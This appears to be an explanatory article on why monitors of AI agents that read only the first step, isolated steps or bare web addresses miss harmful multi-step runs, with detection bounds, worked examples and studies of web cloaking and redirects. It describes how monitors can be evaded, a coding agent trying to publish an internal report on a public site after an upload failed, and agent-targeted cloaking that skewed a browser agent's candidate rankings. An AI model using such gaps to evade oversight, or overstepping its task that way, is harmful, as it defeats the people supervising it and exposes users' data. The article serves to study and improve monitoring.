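# What monitors miss when they inspect only the first step of multi-step agent actions

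## Agents, trajectories and monitors

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, seeing the results and acting again. Agents write and run software, search company files, send messages and browse the web, some of them for hours at a stretch. Because these actions have effects outside the conversation, developers pair agents with monitors, which are programs, often AI models themselves, that review an agent's behaviour and flag or block what looks harmful. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor that reads only the first action, the first tool request or the first web address can pass a run that turns harmful later.

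### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The agent software sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then either writes an answer or requests a tool call, in which a program does something for the agent, such as running a command or opening a page. The software carries out the call, adds the output to the end of the text it sent before, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model answers the user. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

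A step is one action together with its result. A trajectory is the full ordered record of a run, from the user's request to the last step, and a prefix is the part that has happened so far. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses aₜ for the action the agent proposes at step t and oₜ for the observation returned after the action runs, so the history before step t is (a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁). A monitor must decide whether to allow aₜ before oₜ exists, so it can check the requested action but not its result.

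Suppose an employee asks an agent to collect material for a project and put it where the team can reach it. The agent searches the company's drive, finds an internal file with unannounced prices, and moves it to a shared folder. About twenty steps later, after saving a summary in the same folder, the agent creates a public link to the folder so that an outside partner can read the summary. Together, these actions expose confidential prices on the open internet, although each one is routine and doesn't look odd by itself.

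*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) starts from a very similar case, in which an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a real near miss involving Anthropic's coding agent. When an internal report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. That last action was conspicuous because it would have sent an internal report to a public site, whereas the last call in the shared-folder case names only a folder.

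### What a monitor receives and returns

Developers often call a monitor of this kind a guard model, which *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines as an auxiliary model that assesses another model's inputs or outputs without modifying it. The guard that Zheng and colleagues trained accepts either a finished trajectory or a prefix plus the action the agent proposes next. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, reports whether a source of risk is present and of what type, and, where it can, gives the number of the unsafe step. They keep the verdict separate from the source of risk because a web page may contain planted instructions, and the run is still safe if the agent recognises them and carries on with its task. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give their monitor three verdicts, which let an action continue, stop it, or pause the task to ask the user a question.

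A monitor can prevent harm if it judges an action before the agent takes it, but afterwards it can only limit the harm. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies review their internal agents' actions afterwards. Monitors read transcripts of the actions, and human reviewers examine what the monitors flag and decide how to respond. GovAI asks companies to report the time between an attack and its detection, because the delay determines how much damage a review can still undo.

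Monitors also differ in which parts of each step they read. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), an AI monitor may currently review the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes down before it acts), or both. Reading the chain of thought is useful because an intention may appear there before any action reveals it, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, acknowledges that this kind of monitoring misses some misbehaviour. A monitor can also work without reading the text, as in *Agent Safety From Within*, whose method computes a safety score from a model's internal states.

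Giving a monitor more text does not always make it more accurate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews risky actions before they run and reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The company removes the agent's own prose so that it cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they can carry hostile instructions. When its engineers put both back in, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Without them, however, the classifier has to judge the agent's behaviour by its commands alone. In the shared-folder case, it would see the file's name and every command since, but not the prices inside the file.

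A monitor's observation window is the part of a trajectory it can read when it makes its decision. The table shows what four kinds of monitor would see when the agent proposes the public link.

| Monitor | What it has read by then | Can it prevent the disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| First-step monitor, whose window ends after the first step or the first few | The search that found the file | No, it gave its verdict some twenty steps earlier |
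| Step-level monitor without history, which judges each proposed action alone | The request for a link to a folder | Yes, but the request looks ordinary |
| Step-level monitor with history | The search, the move, everything since, and the request | Yes |
| Whole-trajectory monitor, which judges a run from its complete record | Nothing until the run ends | No, though people can withdraw the link after it flags the run |

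### Measuring a monitor's errors

In a simple example, a monitor gives each of five recorded runs a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The two harmful runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three harmless runs score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If the developer sets the alarm threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags one of the two harmful runs, so its recall, the share of harmful runs that it flags, is 50%. It also flags one of the three harmless runs, a false positive rate of 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches both harmful runs at the same false positive rate. Lowering it further to 0.15 only adds a second false positive, since both harmful runs are already flagged.

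AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on any particular alarm level. The five runs make six such pairs, and the harmful run scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.4 and the harmless run scores 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. A monitor with a respectable AUROC can still be useless if the only alarm level that catches the harmful runs also produces more false alarms than reviewers can handle.

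Dhodapkar and Pishori tested an AI judge on real recordings of 38 harmful runs and 34 safe ones. The judge looked at every step with no memory of earlier steps. It flagged 20 of the harmful runs, a recall of 52.6%, and 13 of the safe ones, a false positive rate of 38.2%. Because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from 37% to 68%.

It also matters whether a rate counts runs or single actions. Anthropic reports its classifier's rates per action. The classifier has two stages, a fast filter that leans towards blocking and a slower one that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. However, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that had overstepped the user's wishes.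 At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, an agent with 200 checked actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. For this reason, the system returns a refusal to the agent as a reason to try another way instead of ending the session.

### Three forms of first-step inspection

The simplest form of first-step inspection is a monitor that checks only the opening actions of a run. In the shared-folder case, it would check the search of the company drive and correctly find nothing wrong with that step.

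In another form of first-step inspection, the monitor judges a web address without the page it leads to. The address shows where the agent is going, and perhaps who owns the site, but the content arrives only after the monitor's decision. When an agent fetches a page, Anthropic's classifier checks only the request, so the company runs a separate probe on the returned content. The probe scans the content before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it looks like an attempt to take over the agent.

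The third form is approving a tool once, at installation, which is perhaps the form people least recognise as a first-step inspection. Many agents get extra tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside programs. Bolin mentions, as a practical nuisance, that these servers can change their list of tools mid-conversation. Codex's sandbox, which limits what commands can touch, does not cover these tools, so they have to enforce their own limits. According to *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), protection in many attacks first fails at this stage, when someone selects, configures or trusts a tool too early.

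Standing permissions for commands work the same way. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking the user. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly anything. A user who writes such a rule has one command in mind, but also approves every later command that the rule covers.

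### Why inspections stop early

The most tangible reason is the amount of computation. Bolin points out that because the agent software resends the whole conversation at each step, the total amount of text it sends grows with the square of the conversation's length. The same is true of the text a monitor reads if it rereads the history before every action. If each step adds one page to the record, then over a run of 100 steps a first-step monitor reads one page, a whole-trajectory monitor reads 100, and a monitor that rereads everything before every action reads 5,050. Reusing earlier computation reduces the work considerably. When the old text is an exact prefix of the new, Codex can store the work already done on it, and the computation needed to run the model then grows only in proportion to the conversation's length.

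Monitoring also adds delay. The memoryless judge in Dhodapkar and Pishori's test took 588 milliseconds per step, or about a minute over 100 steps. Developers can run fewer checks without stopping early by choosing which actions to check by their type rather than their place in the run. Claude Code, for example, skips the classifier for file reads and searches, since they cannot change anything, and runs it on shell commands, web fetches and other actions that could do damage.

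Human monitors are limited by their concentration. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic classifier refused the same commands 89% of the time. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But its usage data also suggest that people scrutinise plans more than individual steps, since users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval and only 3% of individual permission requests.

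Monitors also inspect the first action to stop harm before it starts. Blocking the first action of a harmful run prevents everything after it, which no later intervention can do. But the first action reveals little about whether a run is harmful. Gu and colleagues label each harmful run with the step where risk first shows, the step that breaks the rule and the last step at which stopping still helps. They give the example of an agent that handles personal data for a report it has permission to write. A monitor that raised the alarm as soon as the data appeared would block legitimate work, as would one that stopped an agent from searching the company drive.

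### Checking every step in isolation

A monitor can inspect every step of a run and still miss a disclosure. *PASTABench* (2026), a set of 1,139 recorded runs for testing monitors, responds to the complaint that step-by-step evaluations treat each action on its own and lose track of risk that builds up, while evaluations of the whole run usually come too late to intervene. Dhodapkar and Pishori formally describe how every action in a run can pass a test of whether it is safe in its immediate context while the run as a whole breaks a rule.

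This failure resembles that of a first-step monitor, but the missing information is different. The first-step monitor never receives the request for a public link, whereas the isolated check receives it in time to block it but has no record that the folder now holds confidential prices. Extending the inspection to the end of the run would help only the first-step monitor. The isolated check needs a memory of earlier actions, and a short one may not be enough. When Dhodapkar and Pishori gave their judge the three most recent actions as context, it caught 22 of the 38 harmful runs instead of 20, and its false alarms rose from 13 to 16 of the 34 safe ones. In the shared-folder case, about twenty steps separate the file's move from the link request, so a window of three actions would no longer include the move.

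## What a limited view can and cannot detect

What a monitor misses by reading only part of a run depends on when the evidence appears. In the shared-folder case, it appears at the very end. In other harmful runs, a warning sign appears many steps before the damage, and a monitor with a short window can catch some of these runs.

### Signal, boundary and last preventable step

Gu and colleagues label three steps in every harmful run: the signal step, s, where the risk first becomes visible in the run so far; the boundary step, b, which breaks the rule; and the last preventable step, h, after which stopping the agent comes too late. They always occur in the order s ≤ b ≤ h, and they can coincide.

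The labelling instructions make these definitions stricter. Only the agent's own actions count as signals, so a malicious user request or an instruction planted on a web page doesn't count. A signal must show concrete intent or preparation for the violation that follows. If no action before b does so, s is the same step as b. Gathering information doesn't cross the boundary merely because the agent misuses the information later.

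In the shared-folder case, the search is step 1, the move to the shared folder is step 2, and the request for a public link is step 22. The link breaks the company's confidentiality rule and exposes the prices at the same moment, so b = h = 22. No earlier action shows any intention to publish. The move put the material where the team could reach it, as the employee wanted. So s is also 22, and a monitor has good reason to stop the agent only at that step.

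Suppose instead that the agent messages the outside partner at step 18, promising access to the folder, then creates the link at step 22 and emails it at step 23, and that nobody can find the link without the email. The landmarks now fall at different steps, with s = 18, b = 22 and h = 23, and there are six steps at which an alarm would be both justified and useful.

A monitor that reads no further than step k cannot find concrete evidence of harm in a run where s is greater than k, because by definition no action in the first k steps points to the violation. This limit applies to the most capable AI model as well as to a short list of forbidden commands. A monitor that reads five steps would pass both versions of the shared-folder run. One that reads twenty steps could catch the version with the early promise, but not the original.

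Gu and colleagues accept that s is partly subjective, since it depends on how much evidence a reviewer considers sufficient. A strict reviewer might put it at step 2, on the view that unannounced prices should never leave their original folder. The irreversible action fixes h, so Gu and colleagues time a monitor's alarms against h instead. An AI model placed the labels after reading each run to the end, and this hindsight can make an early step look more suspicious than it would have at the time. A second model then checked each label against only the steps visible at that point, which should have removed some of this bias.

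But an earlier s does not by itself make early detection possible. If the move at step 2 counts as the signal, a two-step monitor has that evidence, but the same evidence appears in every harmless run in which someone moves an internal file to a team folder.

### A ceiling on every monitor with the same view

The evidence in a view therefore depends on how different harmful and harmless runs look in it. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, turn this into a limit on detection. Their own subject is harmful programs that a group of agents assembles from harmless-looking fragments, but the limit is general:

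recall − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For any set of possible observations, such as first actions that are shell commands, harmful runs produce an observation in the set with one probability and harmless runs with another. The total variation distance is the largest gap between these two probabilities across all such sets. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce every observation equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same observation.

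The table gives an invented case in which a monitor learns only what type of action comes first.

| First action | Harmless runs | Harmful runs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 65% | 62% | −3 |
| Open a file | 30% | 28% | −2 |
| Run a command | 5% | 10% | +5 |

The set of first steps with the largest gap between recall and false positive rate contains only the commands, so the distance is 0.05. A monitor that flags every run beginning with a command has a recall of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%. If it also flags runs that begin by opening a file, its recall rises to 38% and false positive rate to 35%, so the gap shrinks to 3 points. At a distance of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 5%, no monitor that sees only the first step can have a recall above 10%. If one run in a hundred is harmful, then 10,000 runs include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor that flags only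 commands catches 10 of them and raises 495 false alarms.

The proof is short. For each possible observation o, let φ(o) be the probability that the monitor flags it. Recall is the sum of φ(o) times the probability of o among harmful runs, and the false positive rate is the same sum with the probabilities among harmless runs. Subtracting one from the other gives

recall − false positive rate = Σ φ(o) × [P_harmful(o) − P_harmless(o)]

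Leaving out the terms with negative brackets cannot make the sum smaller. The remaining brackets are positive and φ(o) is a probability, so replacing φ(o) with 1 cannot make the sum smaller either. The result is the sum of all the positive differences, which equals the total variation distance, or 5 points for commands in the table. This limit does not depend on φ, the monitor's behaviour, so it applies to every monitor with this view, whatever its size, training or instructions.

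Hu and Wang derive a similar ceiling for AUROC. If the distance between the first steps of harmful and harmless runs is d, AUROC is at most ½ + d − d²/2, or about 0.549 for a distance of 0.05. If a monitor reaches an AUROC of 0.9 on first steps, the distance must therefore be at least 0.4. An AUROC of 0.5 does not prove that the first steps are alike, because the monitor may be failing to use evidence that is there. Hu and Wang do not estimate the distance, which would be hard for real transcripts because almost every observation is unique.

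A developer can check each step separately and raise the alarm if any one looks suspicious, but this accumulates false alarms as well as evidence. Hu and Wang show that recall over the whole run is at most the sum of the false positive rates at each step plus the sum of the distances at each step. Suppose a run has 20 steps and the developer wants no more than 5% of harmless runs to trigger an alarm. A false positive rate of 0.25% per check guarantees this, but if the distance at each step is 0.005, recall over the whole run cannot exceed 15%. If each check instead had a false positive rate of 5% and errors were independent, 64% of harmless runs would trigger an alarm. This limit does not apply to monitors that read the steps together, because two runs can differ greatly as a whole even when their individual steps look much the same.

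### The ceiling at the start of a run

Hu and Wang prove their bound for a monitor that sees one fragment, but the proof doesn't depend on this restriction, so the bound also holds for a monitor that sees a prefix. Let dₖ be the distance between harmless and harmful runs when the monitor reads their first k steps. dₖ never decreases as k grows, because a monitor that sees a longer prefix can ignore the extra steps.

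*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a more general version for monitors that must allow or block each action. For any given information and tolerated miss rate, there is a lowest achievable rate of blocking harmless actions. No rule, combination of models or wrapper can achieve a lower rate with the same information, and more information never raises it. This is the theoretical case for longer windows, but it concerns the best possible rule, and a real classifier can still use extra text badly, as Anthropic's did.

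In an experiment by Ray, a judge needed to know the source of an instruction to detect unauthorised tool calls, and had to be capable enough to use that information. The experiment used 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can take over an agent. Each call came in two versions with identical wording, one where the instruction behind it came from the user and one where it came from untrusted tool output. A judge that reads only the action can do no better than chance at picking the unauthorised version. When also given the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56.1% of pairs, and one with half a billion parameters stayed at 50%.

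In other runs, dₖ is exactly zero for the first several steps. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact, which makes a certain action permitted in one version and forbidden in the other. In the forbidden version of one task, a user asks for last week's sales figures, and the export command needs an access token. At step 5 the agent opens a configuration file and finds a colleague's personal token, and at step 6 it uses the token anyway.

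Until the deciding fact appears, the agent sees the same content in both versions. Any monitor that stops reading before that point flags both versions equally often, so its recall equals its false positive rate. This includes monitors that read the agent's internal activations, since these also depend only on what the agent has seen so far. As expected, measured AUROCs before the deciding fact were between 0.48 and 0.51. Gu and colleagues built similar pairs for training, matching each of 512 harmful runs with a harmless run that has the same record up to the boundary step, where one permission, recipient, source or action differs. An alarm at any shared step would also stop the harmless run.

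Ordinary failures can also begin with valid steps. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) points out that a web agent's failed run may share its early steps with successful runs, so it is a mistake to label every prefix of a failed run as failing. The paper instead looks for the first critical error that is never corrected and is associated with the final failure. Whether an error fits this description depends on what the agent does next, so a monitor that has to decide mid-run can only estimate the probability of failure from the steps so far.

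Early steps can still carry evidence. Fayyazi and colleagues and Gu and colleagues designed their pairs to be identical at the start, but most real runs have no counterpart that starts the same way. In real traffic, d₁ could be large. For example, some users ask for something openly harmful, which is informative even though the request does not count as a signal step. The bound only limits what a monitor can do at a given distance, so someone still has to measure how much harmful and harmless runs differ early on.

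Early evidence can also come from the user's request alone, which makes it less useful. In a case study, *Agent Safety From Within* revealed harmful runs to several detectors one piece at a time. At one point, a monitor with a fixed threshold would have raised the alarm because of the user's request, before the agent had done anything wrong. Harmful requests also appear in runs where the agent refuses, which are safe. If an agent refuses 80 of every 100 openly harmful requests, a monitor that flags all 100 is right about only 20 of the runs. These false positives may be easier to tolerate than others, since stopping a run that would have ended in a refusal destroys little useful work.

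### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The bounds above allow for error, but a developer may also want a guarantee that an agent will never break a certain rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analyses mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and stop it when it is about to violate a rule, as firewalls and most operating system access controls do. These mechanisms have access to the program's past steps but not its future ones. Schneider proves that they can enforce a rule only if every violation contains a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning of a run that no continuation can put right.

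One of his examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The mechanism starts in the first of two states, "no file read", which allows any action. When the program first reads a file, the mechanism switches to "file read", which allows any action except sending a message. The sequence "read, calculate, send" is a bad prefix because nothing the program does afterwards can undo the violation. "Read, calculate" is not a bad prefix, since the program might never send anything. To enforce the rule over a run of any length, the mechanism only has to store whether the program has read a file.

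If a violation becomes irreparable only after step k, the first k steps of that run are also the beginning of some acceptable run. A monitor that reads only those steps cannot distinguish the two runs, so it either lets the violation through or blocks the acceptable run too. The only rules it can enforce without mistakes are therefore those whose every violation completes a bad prefix within k steps. For example, a monitor that reads only the first step can enforce "the first action must not delete a folder" but not "never delete a folder".

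Ray applies the same theory to agents that use tools. One rule in that paper caps the total that an assistant may transfer to any one recipient per day. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the assistant sends one recipient $300 at steps 2, 8, 14 and 20, all on the same day. Each transfer is well below the cap, but the fourth brings the total to $1,200, so the shortest bad prefix is 20 steps long. A monitor that reads only the first five steps sees one $300 transfer. A monitor that checks every transfer and keeps a running total for each recipient can block the fourth without storing or rereading the rest of the transcript.

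A monitor with a short window can still prevent the violation by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider notes that enforcing any stricter rule also enforces the original one, but that it forbids some acceptable runs and, in the extreme case, all runs. In the shared-folder case, a two-step monitor could ban agents from moving internal files to shared folders. This would keep the prices private, but agents could no longer do the job the employee wanted done.

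Even a monitor that follows a run to its end cannot enforce some rules. "A customer who pays eventually receives the service" has no bad prefix, because the service might still arrive after any wait. Setting a deadline of a fixed number of steps solves this. A deadline in seconds also creates a bad prefix, but the monitor cannot prevent the violation, because stopping the program does not stop the clock. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined the theory to cover events that a monitor can observe but not prevent.

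Information flow is even harder to detect. A summary reveals the unannounced prices if it would have read differently had the prices been different, and the record of a single run is not enough to determine that. Schneider concludes that monitors meant to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter substitute, such as the ban on sending after reading. This substitute works only if its designer has identified every way to send a message, and Schneider warns that some may lie deep inside the system. In the shared-folder case, a monitor that checks for emails and uploads would not treat the public link as a way to send information.

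### How many harmful runs fall inside the window

A rule such as "do not email personal information to people outside the approved list" needs a judgement about what the email contains, and even a good judge makes errors. The share of harmful runs that a monitor catches then depends both on how many of them show a signal within its window and on how often it recognises a signal that it has read:

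share caught = share of harmful runs with s ≤ k × recall on visible signals

In an invented example, 10% of harmful runs show a signal at step 1, another 30% at steps 2 to 5, and the remaining 60% later. The monitor recognises 90% of the signals it reads.

| What the monitor reads | Harmful runs with a signal in view | Harmful runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Steps 1 to 5 | 40% | 36% |
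| The whole run | 100% | 90% |

Making the first-step monitor perfect would raise its catch rate only from 9% to 10%, while letting the existing monitor read four more steps would raise it to 36%. A monitor that recognises only half of all signals but reads whole runs would catch 50%, more than a perfect monitor that reads five steps. The benefit of reading more steps would be smaller if most signals came early, so a developer choosing a window needs to know where signals occur in their own agents' runs. The 90% in the last row counts as prevention only if the monitor gives its verdict by step h.

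The table leaves out harmful runs that a monitor flags by chance. If a run without a visible signal looks exactly like a harmless one, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate will flag 5% of those runs too. For the first-step monitor, this adds 5% of the remaining 90%, bringing the total to 13.5%. The total variation bound caps detection at 15% here, because the distance cannot exceed 10%, the share of harmful runs that differ from harmless ones at step 1. The chance detections would have little practical use, since a person reviewing the flagged first step would find nothing wrong and would probably dismiss the alarm.

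A developer who can check only five of a run's twenty steps could choose them at random. If one step is revealing, the sample has a 25% chance of including it. If three are revealing, the chance of including at least one is about 60%, since the chance of missing all three is (15/20) × (14/19) × (13/18), or about 40%. These figures are upper limits on the chance of detection, because the monitor may fail to flag a revealing step that it reads.

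In the invented example, if each run had only one revealing step, reading the first five steps would catch the signal in 40% of runs, compared with 25% for random sampling. But random sampling is equally likely to catch a signal at any step, including a late one such as step 15, which a monitor that always reads the first five steps would miss.

The monitor would have to read 18 of the 20 steps to raise that chance to 90% for a run with one revealing step, or 11 for a run with three. Sampling works worst when the monitor needs to read two particular steps together, as it does with the file's move and the public link. A random sample of five of the 20 steps includes both only about 5% of the time.

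## Web pages and links that change after the check

A monitor can see from a web address where an agent is about to send a request, but the address is weak evidence of what the agent will receive. To open a page, the agent's software looks up which server currently answers for the domain name and sends it a request, which includes the agent's network address and usually the name of its browser or other software. The server replies with a page, a refusal or a redirect to another address. Code in the page may change what appears, and more content may load when the agent clicks a button or submits a form. The site's owner controls nearly all of this and can change it at any time without changing the address.

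Most sites use this freedom for ordinary reasons, such as sending smaller pages to phones or updating the news. Fraudsters use it for cloaking, which means serving different content to different visitors, so that a security scanner gets a harmless page and a victim gets the harmful one. Many of the measurements come from research on phishing, in which a fake page tricks people into giving away passwords or card details. Defenders look for these pages with crawlers, programs that open web pages automatically, and add the harmful ones to blocklists that browsers check before opening an address. Crawlers resemble first-step monitors because they often inspect a page once and other people then rely on the verdict.

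### Different pages for different visitors

*Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) measured how often cloaking occurred in Google's search results and advertisements. The researchers, most of them at Google, opened each page with 11 visitor profiles, ranging from a bare request under the name of Google's crawler to a full browser on a home or mobile connection. They repeated every visit three times to learn how much a page varied by itself. A classifier then compared the text, layout, images and redirects that each profile received. On about 95,000 pages with known labels, the classifier had a recall of 82% and a false positive rate of 0.9%.

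They then ran it on 135,577 addresses from searches for luxury goods and from ads for health products and mobile apps. It flagged 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the ads. The researchers chose these subjects because fraudsters favour them, so the figures don't describe the web as a whole. An earlier study they cite estimated that only 2.2% of searches for trending terms contained cloaked results.

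The classifier's errors also affect the figures. The share of pages it flags is its recall times the true share of cloaked pages, plus its false positive rate times the share of uncloaked pages. If its error rates were the same on the new pages, the true shares would be about 13% for search results and 4.9% for ads. For the ads, misses and false alarms would cancel out, but about one in six flagged ads would still be a false alarm.

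Invernizzi and colleagues also obtained ten cloaking packages from underground forums, at prices from $167 to $13,188. One contained a list of more than 50 million network addresses, including those of 30 security companies, nine search companies and several universities. A security company that scans from its own network may therefore receive a clean page every time. Nine years later, *PhishParrot* (2025) describes the same weakness in detectors, which lose accuracy when they keep visiting from the same or a known environment. A better detector doesn't solve this, because the ceiling from total variation distance still applies. If a cloaked site sends the scanner a page that an honest site could equally well have sent, no analysis of that page can distinguish the two sites.

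*PhishFarm* (2019), by Oest, Safaei and colleagues, measured how much cloaking weakened people's protection, which the figures above do not show. With PayPal's permission, the researchers built 2,380 harmless imitations of phishing sites on previously unused domain names. Each site used one of six filters, modelled on real phishing software, to control which visitors saw the imitation page. The researchers reported the sites to ten anti-phishing organisations and watched whether browsers began to block them. Simple cloaking reduced the likelihood of blocking by more than 55% on average.

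Because the researchers built the sites and controlled the reports, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than a survey of real phishing sites, where criminals who use cloaking may also be more skilled in other ways. But the main test was in mid-2018, and the organisations improved their detection after the researchers shared the results, so the 55% may not describe current defences.

### Redirects

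Link shorteners, login systems and advertising networks all use redirects, so a redirect is not suspicious in itself. But if a monitor checks only the requested address, a redirect may take the agent to a page the monitor hasn't checked. In the sample from Google, redirects delivered the hidden content in 63.5% of cloaked search results and 26.5% of cloaked ads. Another 60.6% of the cloaked ads changed the page's content without redirecting the visitor, so a monitor that also checked the final address would have had no new address to examine.

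In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) launched 2,862 test phishing sites over nine months and timed how long blocklists took to react. Simple phishing sites appeared on the lists after about 55 minutes on average. Evasion as basic as redirecting through a link shortener raised the average to as much as 2 hours and 58 minutes.

A two-hour delay matters because phishing attacks are short. *Sunrise to Sunset*, a 2020 study of data from a large financial services provider, found that the average attack lasts 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and that anti-phishing organisations detect it about nine hours after the first visit. An extra two hours is nearly a tenth of the 21 hours.

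In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) followed 286,237 reported phishing addresses for five months, revisiting each one every 30 minutes until it stopped responding. Only 18.4% of the addresses ever appeared on Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into Chrome, Safari and Firefox. The average delay before listing was 131 hours for addresses that redirected and 68 hours for those that did not, but the medians were close, at 5.7 and 4.9 hours. Redirection therefore made little difference to the typical delay, but some redirected addresses stayed off the list for a very long time.

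One campaign that imitated Instagram changed the destination of its redirects nine times within 24 hours. If a monitor had approved the original link in the morning, the link would have led to a different page by the afternoon. Blocking the shared destination would stop every link that leads there, but defenders rarely managed it. Lee and colleagues found 1,994 groups of addresses in campaigns that relied heavily on redirects. Google's list flagged at least one address in 189 of these groups, but flagged the destination in only 29.

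### Pages that change after the scan

Even if a scanner follows every redirect and receives the same page a victim would, its verdict could be out of date an hour later. The check-use gap is the time between inspecting something and relying on it. Invernizzi and colleagues mention it as a possible problem for advertisements, since a page that was harmless during review can become harmful once the ad is running. Software and tools can also change after approval.

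Lee and colleagues found that 30,069 of the phishing sites they followed, or 10.5%, changed in structure or behaviour between their first appearance in the data and their removal. Every site had already been reported as phishing when the visits began. The figure therefore shows that some harmful pages keep changing, but it doesn't measure how often a page passes a check while harmless and turns harmful afterwards, which matters most for monitoring agents.

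Lee and colleagues also found that sites whose appearance changed more times survived longer. The median lifespan was 1.9 hours for sites with one visual change and about 17 days for sites with more than 100. They conclude that visual changes help sites avoid detection. This may be true, but their data would show much the same pattern if it were false, because sites that survive longer have more time to accumulate recorded changes. The crawler visited every 30 minutes, so a site had to stay online for at least 50 hours for 100 changes to be recorded, while a site that disappeared after two hours could be checked only about four times.

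The short lives of these sites limit the usefulness of any list compiled in advance. Half of the sites were gone within 5.5 hours of entering the data, and 84% of those that Google's list included were already offline when they appeared on it. An agent's monitor that relied on yesterday's list would have missed many phishing sites while they were live.

### Content behind a click or a form

Sometimes a scanner opens the right page at the right time but misses the harmful part, which appears only after the visitor does something. *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021) studied cloaking by code that runs in the visitor's browser. Its system ran every branch of a page's code, regardless of the conditions the code set, rather than trying to behave like a person. It then compared screenshots of the results to find content that an ordinary scan would miss. It took about 30 seconds per site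 and had a false positive rate of 1.45%.

Among 112,005 phishing sites from 2018 and 2019, the system found this kind of cloaking on 35,067, or 31.3%. The share rose from 23% in 2018 to 34% in 2019. On 58% of the cloaked sites, the phishing page appeared only after an interaction such as a click. The sample came from a database of reported phishing sites, so it omits any that cloaking kept from being noticed, and the true share may be higher.

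Zhang and colleagues then built 150 harmless imitations, 50 for each of three designs that required interaction, and reported them to six anti-phishing organisations. After seven days, Chrome and Opera had blocked none of them. Microsoft Edge had blocked 21, all with the same design, but its filter had misclassified the disguised code as malware without ever reaching the hidden page. A first-step monitor can sometimes catch a harmful action from similarly indirect evidence.

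People had far less trouble than the scanners. The researchers paid 1,000 online workers to open three test pages with the same designs and report what they saw, and 879 gave usable answers. All of them reached the hidden text on one page, 97.7% reached it on another, and only 42.6% reached it on the third, which required them to allow notifications from the site.

Phishing sites can also spread a deception over several pages, requesting nothing on the first page and the password on a later one. Two of the ten packages that Invernizzi and colleagues examined could require visitors to open pages in a set order. Crawlers often break this sequence because they save links and open them later, perhaps from a different machine. The researchers therefore had their crawler finish all its visits to a site within a short period.

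An AI agent is much more like the workers in Zhang and colleagues' test than like the scanners. It clicks buttons and fills in forms to do its task, so it will reach pages that a scan of the opening address never touched. A click can load new content without changing the address, so a monitor that checks addresses may not get another chance to intervene.

### When the visitor is an AI agent

Agents are often easy to recognise because many AI companies publish the name and network addresses of their page-fetching software, so that site owners can decide whether to admit it. A site can also use this information to send agents a different page from the one people see. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) note in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* that with older forms of cloaking, people who clicked on a cloaked search result eventually saw the page, whereas an agent's user normally sees only the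 agent's answer.

Two security vendors demonstrated the danger in 2025 on websites they had built. In SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), the Atlas browser scored five fictional job candidates from their web pages. The server sent AI visitors an inflated résumé for one candidate, who came first with 88 points out of 100. When the testers gave Atlas the résumés a human visitor would see, the same candidate scored 26 and came last, while the other four scores did not change. The inflated résumé contained no instructions to the agent, so a filter for planted commands would have found nothing.

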